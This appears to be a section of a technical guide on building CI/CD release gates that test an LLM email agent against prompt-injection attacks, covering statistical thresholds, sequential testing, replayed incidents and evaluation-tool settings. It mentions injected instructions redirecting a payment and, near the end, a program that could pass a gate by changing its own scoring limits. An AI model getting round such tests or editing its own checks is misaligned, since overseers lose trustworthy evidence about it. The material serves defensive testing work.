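The pipeline should run whenever something changes that can affect the agent's behaviour, such as the model, the instructions, a tool or the detector's alarm threshold. An example in *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, from the open-source testing tool Promptfoo, starts the tests only when a developer edits the folder of prompts or the test configuration. A change to a tool's code elsewhere wouldn't start them. An unannounced update by the model's provider wouldn't either, which is one reason to run tests every night. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) treats a provider's forced move to a new model as a release in its own right.

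Running every test on every change would be slow and expensive, so the company could divide the work like this:

| When | What runs | What blocks | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Code checks without a model, recorded incidents, repeats of attacks that once worked | Any failure | Tests that could not run |
| Every night | 500 stored attacks, 1,000 harmless tasks, staged attacks, a replayed day of email | A result outside the limits set for chance | A warning when a result is close to its limit |
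| Before a release | 2,830 hidden attacks, adaptive campaigns, a drill with the security analyst | More than three successful hidden attacks | The results of the adaptive campaigns |

The nightly run comes too late to keep a change out of the shared code, but it can block the release.

The checks on every change can be very fast. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its pipeline runs 225 checks in 2.39 seconds without calling a model, while a single live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. The checks cover the code around the model, such as the part that recalculates prices, so they can't show whether the model would follow an injected instruction. Song therefore also runs 5–15% of the model-based tests on each change, including every safety test. Song advises against using a cheaper model for these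 tests, because models differ in how well they follow instructions.

The pipeline should store each response, the judge's verdict and the exact versions that produced them. Song's "release manifest" lists the prompts, model, tool definitions and judging instructions that belong together, and the company returns to an earlier manifest if a release goes wrong. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a rise in successful attacks came from the agent or the judge. Erez and colleagues found that the choice of judge alone can greatly change the attack success rate, so the judge's version should stay fixed. If the judge has to change, the company can compare the old and new versions on the same stored responses.

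*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict to passing and blocking, "inconclusive", for results whose confidence interval includes the limit. If an agent must complete at least 85% of its tasks, 45 successes in 50 trials are inconclusive, because the interval extends down to 79%. The same 90% success rate just passes with 200 trials. An inconclusive result can trigger more tests automatically, and a person needs to review it only if those are inconclusive too.

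### Why "block above 2%" fails

Nightly tests can use attacks that are harder than most real ones, because an attack that almost never works is unlikely to reveal a small decline in security. If the current agent obeys 2% of these attacks, an average of 10 will succeed in each run of 500. By chance, 11 or more will succeed in about four runs out of ten, so a rule that blocks any version above 2% would block an unchanged agent that often.

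| Successes needed to block | Blocked if the rate is still 2% | Blocked if it rises to 3% | Blocked if it doubles to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 88% | 99% |
| 16 | 5% | 43% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 12% | 53% |

Blocking at 16 successful attacks cuts false blocks to about 5% and still catches a doubling of the attack success rate 85% of the time. It misses a rise to 3% more than half the time. Catching smaller changes requires more attacks or a paired comparison.

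Reruns can weaken the gate. If a developer may run the test up to three times and keep the best result, a version whose rate has doubled passes 39% of the time instead of 15%, assuming independent runs. The company should decide how many reruns to allow, and how to combine their results, before seeing any results.

The table also assumes that every attack has the same chance of success. In a stored suite, some attacks may work almost every time and others never, so the total varies less between runs. If eight attacks always succeed and the rest produce two more on average, blocking at 13 successes would keep false blocks near 5%, and blocking at 16 would be too lenient.

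*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) checked this kind of stability by running 60 attacks three times. In 27 of 30 categories, the number of successes varied by at most one across runs. The categories averaged only two attacks each, though, so the counts had little room to vary. A better check is to run the whole gate many times on an unchanged system and count the false blocks.

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, randomly split the 1,136 users of a business-analysis agent into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves' logs as if they came from two versions of the agent. A standard test on their seven metrics raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, compared with about 28% expected for seven independent metrics. The test treated every exchange as independent, although a few heavy users could shift a metric's overall rate. Counting by user and calibrating each metric's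 limit on half of the splits reduced the false alarm rate to 4.5% on the other half.

Ren and Ahn also altered the logs to simulate defects of increasing severity. The gate had an 80% chance of catching a defect only if it raised the share of failed answers by at least 3.2 percentage points from the normal level of 3.6%. The calibrated gate therefore rarely raises false alarms but catches only large regressions at this agent's level of traffic. They had not yet used it on a real release.

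Planted defects are informative only if some are subtle. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a deliberately damaged prompt lowered the share of responses that followed policy by 93 and 97 percentage points on two datasets, drops so large that almost any gate would block the prompt.

A gate's good record in use can also mislead. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that a gate approved 36 of 38 runs in four weeks and that no approved version later triggered a rollback. This evidence came from the gate's own later runs, so it would not have revealed a fault that the gate can't detect.

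### Many gates at once

If the company has ten independent gates, each with a 5% false block rate, an unchanged agent fails at least one of them 40% of the time. Lowering each gate's false block rate to 0.5% could bring the combined rate back to about 5%. With the 500 attacks above, that means blocking at 20 successes, and the chance of catching a doubling of the attack success rate falls from 85% to 53%.

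A confirmation run loses less of the gate's statistical power. When a run reaches 16 successes, the pipeline runs a second, independent set of 500 attacks and blocks the version only if that set also reaches 16. This catches a doubling of the attack success rate 72% of the time, and all ten gates together falsely block about 2% of unchanged versions. Few unchanged versions need the second run, so it adds little testing.

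Bhardwaj uses the *Holm–Bonferroni correction*. It starts from each gate's *p-value*, the chance of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed. With ten gates, the smallest p-value must be at most 5%/10 to block, the next smallest at most 5%/9, and so on until one exceeds its limit. This keeps the overall false block rate at or below 5% and catches somewhat more real regressions than a 0.5% limit for every gate.

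Replacing all the gates with one overall score would avoid the problem but create a worse one, because an average can easily hide a serious fault. Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke parts of the ordering agent, one at a time. When they made its filter for hostile input let everything through, the overall pass rate fell by only 5 percentage points, while the pass rate for the filter's own checks fell by 63. Across six such faults, the overall rate fell by 2 to 6 points and the rate for the matching group of checks fell by 25 to 91. The large drops are unsurprising, since the researchers chose the faults themselves and each group of checks existed to test the part they broke.

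Their pipeline also marks a group with no tests as "uncovered" instead of giving it a perfect score. Four of its 23 groups were uncovered, including the agent's memory.

### Stopping when the result is clear

The nightly run doesn't always need all 500 attacks. In a *sequential test*, the pipeline updates the evidence after each attack and stops once it is strong enough. To decide between a rate of 2% and one of 4%, it can calculate this total after n attacks with s successes:

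$$\Lambda_n=s\,\ln\frac{0.04}{0.02}+(n-s)\,\ln\frac{0.96}{0.98}$$

Each successful attack adds 0.693 to a running total, and each failed attack subtracts 0.021. For a false block rate of about 5% and an 85% chance of catching a doubling, the pipeline blocks the version when the total reaches ln(0.85/0.05) = 2.83 and passes it when the total falls to ln(0.15/0.95) = −1.85.

A version that resists the first 90 attacks passes immediately, and one that obeys five of the first 35 fails. On average, the test takes about 250 attacks if the rate is still 2% and just under 300 if it has doubled to 4%. A rate near 3% takes longest, averaging about 400 attacks, and some runs go well past 500. The company therefore needs to set a maximum number of attacks, after which the result counts as inconclusive.

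In Bhardwaj's experiments with agents on four models, a sequential test needed 22 trials where the fixed design used 100. But every agent passed every trial, so the experiments couldn't show how well the test detects a fall in the pass rate. Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints" of the agents' behaviour, including the length and structure of their work, and reports that this detected changes 86% of the time. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a decline in security, so a fingerprint alarm is better used to start more tests than to block a release.

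Ordinary significance tests don't allow this kind of early stopping. Checking for a 5% result after each of ten batches would falsely block well over 10% of unchanged versions, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *CELEUS* (2026) uses an *e-process*, a running score that starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow if the system is acceptable. If the pipeline blocks only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever blocking an acceptable system is at most 5%, however often it checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to tests chosen based on earlier results, which is how red teams usually work.

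*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that early stopping also requires the pipeline to run the tests in random order and keep the model unchanged during the run. If the strongest attacks came first, five successes in the first 35 would be poor evidence of the success rate across the whole suite.

### Absolute checks

Some failures should block a release every time, which works best when ordinary code enforces the rule being tested. If the email system is meant to refuse to send attachments to unapproved addresses, a test can submit such a message directly and check that the system refuses it. The result doesn't depend on whether an attacker has fooled the model. Song recommends that, for all sensitive actions, the model propose an action and code outside the model decide whether to allow it.

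An instruction to the model can't make a tool call impossible. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with planted instructions to call a tool. A warning in the prompt reduced the estimated chance of the attack succeeding within ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%. Larger models resist much better, but their resistance is still probabilistic, so the company has to test it statistically.

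A gate's code can also be wrong. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) examined automatic gates in a pipeline where AI agents write software. The gates' own tests found none of the gates' defects, but an independent tester did find them. One gate's tests had used only lists with a single item. The same oversight in testing the email agent could leave in place a rule that checks only the first recipient of a message, so someone other than the rule's author should test the rule.

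When the company fixes a vulnerability in code, it can turn the incident into a permanent test. The tool Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records what the model and tools returned during an incident. It later replays the model's recorded output with the new tool code to check whether the code stops the harmful action. In six example incidents, including a payment redirected by an injection, the faulty code failed the tests and the fixed code passed. The suite runs in 3.6 milliseconds and makes no model calls.

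Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, and their tests caught 51. A simpler replay that also used the tools' recorded output caught none, because it never ran the new code. Most of the changes their tests missed had no effect on the recorded input, and none let the recorded harmful action through. These tests protect against a repeat of the same action, but they can't show whether the model would fall for the same trick, because they don't run the model. The examples were also small and used simulated models.

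If the fix is in the model or its instructions, "must stay fixed" can again only be checked statistically. Song requires every safety test to pass three to five times in a row. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), which tests repaired software, runs each known exploit ten times and allows no failures. An attack that still works 10% of the time would go undetected in five runs 59% of the time and in ten runs 35% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes 29 runs.

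Zero tolerance also blocks more often as the collection of old attacks grows. If each pipeline run tries 100 old attacks five times each, and each attack works once in a thousand tries, 39% of runs include at least one success. Each success reveals a real weakness that someone should investigate, but the latest change may not have caused it. Song forbids dropping a failing case to make a version pass. A case can leave the suite only after a review finds it obsolete.

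### False alarms, harmless tasks and delay

A new detector threshold needs a test on real traffic. The company can save one day's 100,000 messages and run the old and new settings on them. Both settings need the same messages because a detector that averages 40 false alarms a day can easily raise 28 on one day and 52 on another. Reviewers need to read only the messages on which the two settings disagree. The saved day contains about 10 attacks, far too few to measure recall, so the pipeline also has to run the detector on the attack suite.

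Replay works less well for a detector that watches the agent's actions. As Song points out, recorded tool responses are no longer valid once a new version does something the recorded one didn't. The new version has to run live in a test environment, with staged attacks and no access to real customers.

The test environment should closely resemble the real one. *GitInject* (2026) tested injections against AI agents in working software pipelines. Two simulated benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed every attack that the researchers had confirmed on a real pipeline. The benchmarks weren't designed for that setting, but a company could miss attacks in the same way if its test mailbox lacks the real one's forwarding rules.

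For time-to-detect, the nightly run can check whether the alarm comes within a set number of agent steps. Steps are more reliable than seconds because test machines vary in speed. If the alarm is normally late or missing in 5% of attacks, an unchanged system averages 10 failures in 200 staged attacks, and blocking at 16 failures again works well. This threshold falsely blocks an unchanged system about 4% of the time and catches a doubling of the failure rate to 10% about 86% of the time. The nightly run can't include the analyst's response, so the table above includes a drill before each release.

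The pipeline also needs a minimum completion rate for harmless tasks. If the agent normally completes 90% of 1,000 such tasks, blocking a change when the agent completes fewer than 885 will wrongly stop about 5% of changes that don't affect the completion rate, and will catch a fall to 87% about nine times in ten.

After these tests, the company can release the new version to a tenth of its traffic and watch it before going further. This trial can measure false alarms but not the attack success rate, because it would include only about one hostile message a day. At the old rate of 40 false alarms a day across all traffic, the trial would produce about 28 in a week, and a doubling to 56 would be obvious.

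### What current tools count as a failure

A test program returns an *exit code* to the pipeline when it finishes. Zero means success, and the pipeline normally stops at any other number. Tools differ in what they count as a failure, and some of the settings that control this have misleading names.

According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the tool returns exit code 100 if any test fails or the pass rate is below a chosen threshold, and 1 for other errors. The default threshold is 100%, which suits absolute checks but would fail almost any statistical check. Promptfoo's pipeline guide shows a custom script that requires 95% instead. But if the evaluation command before it returns 100 after a single failure, a pipeline that stops at the first error never runs the script. The script also divides successes by successes plus failures, which leaves out tests that crashed. If 400 of 500 tests crashed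 and 96 of the remaining 100 passed, the gate would report 96% and let the version through.

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that the "fail_on_error" setting in Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework, limits how many tests may crash. An evaluation can therefore end with the status "success" even if every attack worked, so the company has to write its own check of the attack success rate. The guide also warns that retrying crashed tests can distort results. If certain attacks tend to crash the agent, retries give them extra chances.

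The command-line reference for garak, the scanner whose judges Erez and colleagues tested, lists an "eval_threshold", which is the score at which a single response counts as a successful attack. The reference lists no option for failing a run when too many attacks succeed, so a separate script has to read garak's report and apply that limit.

garak's report supplies much of what a gating script needs. *Reporting* describes success within k attempts and confidence intervals for groups of at least 30 results. The intervals account for the judge's errors where these are known. By default, garak calculates them by *bootstrapping*, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. If all 500 attacks fail, every resample contains only failures, so the interval has zero width unless the calculation includes judge error. A gate should calculate the upper confidence bound from the raw counts instead.

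PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, needs more work before it can test an agent because it doesn't natively model an agent's state, permissions or tool use, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. A sample Microsoft configuration for a red-teaming package sets limits of zero critical findings, three high-severity findings and a score of 0.3, equivalent to resisting more than 70% of attacks. The 0.3 limit would be far too lenient for the email agent. A limit on the number of findings gets stricter as the test suite grows, because an agent that obeys 0.5% of attacks averages one finding in 200 tests and ten in 2,000.

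A gate also needs a limit on how many tests can crash. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, from the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, treats an attack that couldn't run properly as neither a success nor a failure. The toolkit's report leaves these attacks out of the success rate and shows how many there were. A gate could return "inconclusive" if more than, say, 2% of attacks crashed.

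Even when a test returns the correct exit code, a later command in the same script can return zero and hide the failure, as Grafana Labs warns in its guide to the load-testing tool k6. The company suggests setting a threshold that is certain to fail and confirming that the pipeline stops. The same test works for a security gate and takes a few minutes.

### Hidden attacks, new attacks and overrides

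To keep the hidden attacks useful, the company should store them outside the shared code, run them only before releases and report little more than the result for each category. Storing them elsewhere also hides them from AI coding agents, which can read all the project's files. Song adds that a program that improves an agent must not be able to change the criteria used to score it. Otherwise, the program could pass the gate by raising the limit.

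When the company refreshes the suite, it also has to recalculate the gate's limits, because the approved version may obey a different share of the new attacks. It could do both every quarter. garak's developers have to choose how often to update their reference models, because old models are too easy to outperform and frequent updates make scans hard to compare.

Sometimes someone needs to release a blocked version, for instance because it fixes an urgent flaw. The log should record who approved the exception, why, which result they overrode and when the exception expires. Microsoft recommends sending the scan results to a security review team and keeping the agent out of production until developers have fixed any findings above a set severity and repeated the scan. The separate review stops people under pressure to release from approving their own exceptions.

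Palo Alto Networks' *Reports* describes a tool that lets users overrule the judge's verdict and recalculate the attack success rate. A company using such a tool should keep both the original and recalculated rates, and reviewers should check a sample of the failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

The number of overrides is worth tracking. If the gates falsely block 5% of versions and the company tests 100 a year, it should expect about five false blocks to override. Thirty overrides would suggest that the limits are wrong or that people are approving versions that really failed.
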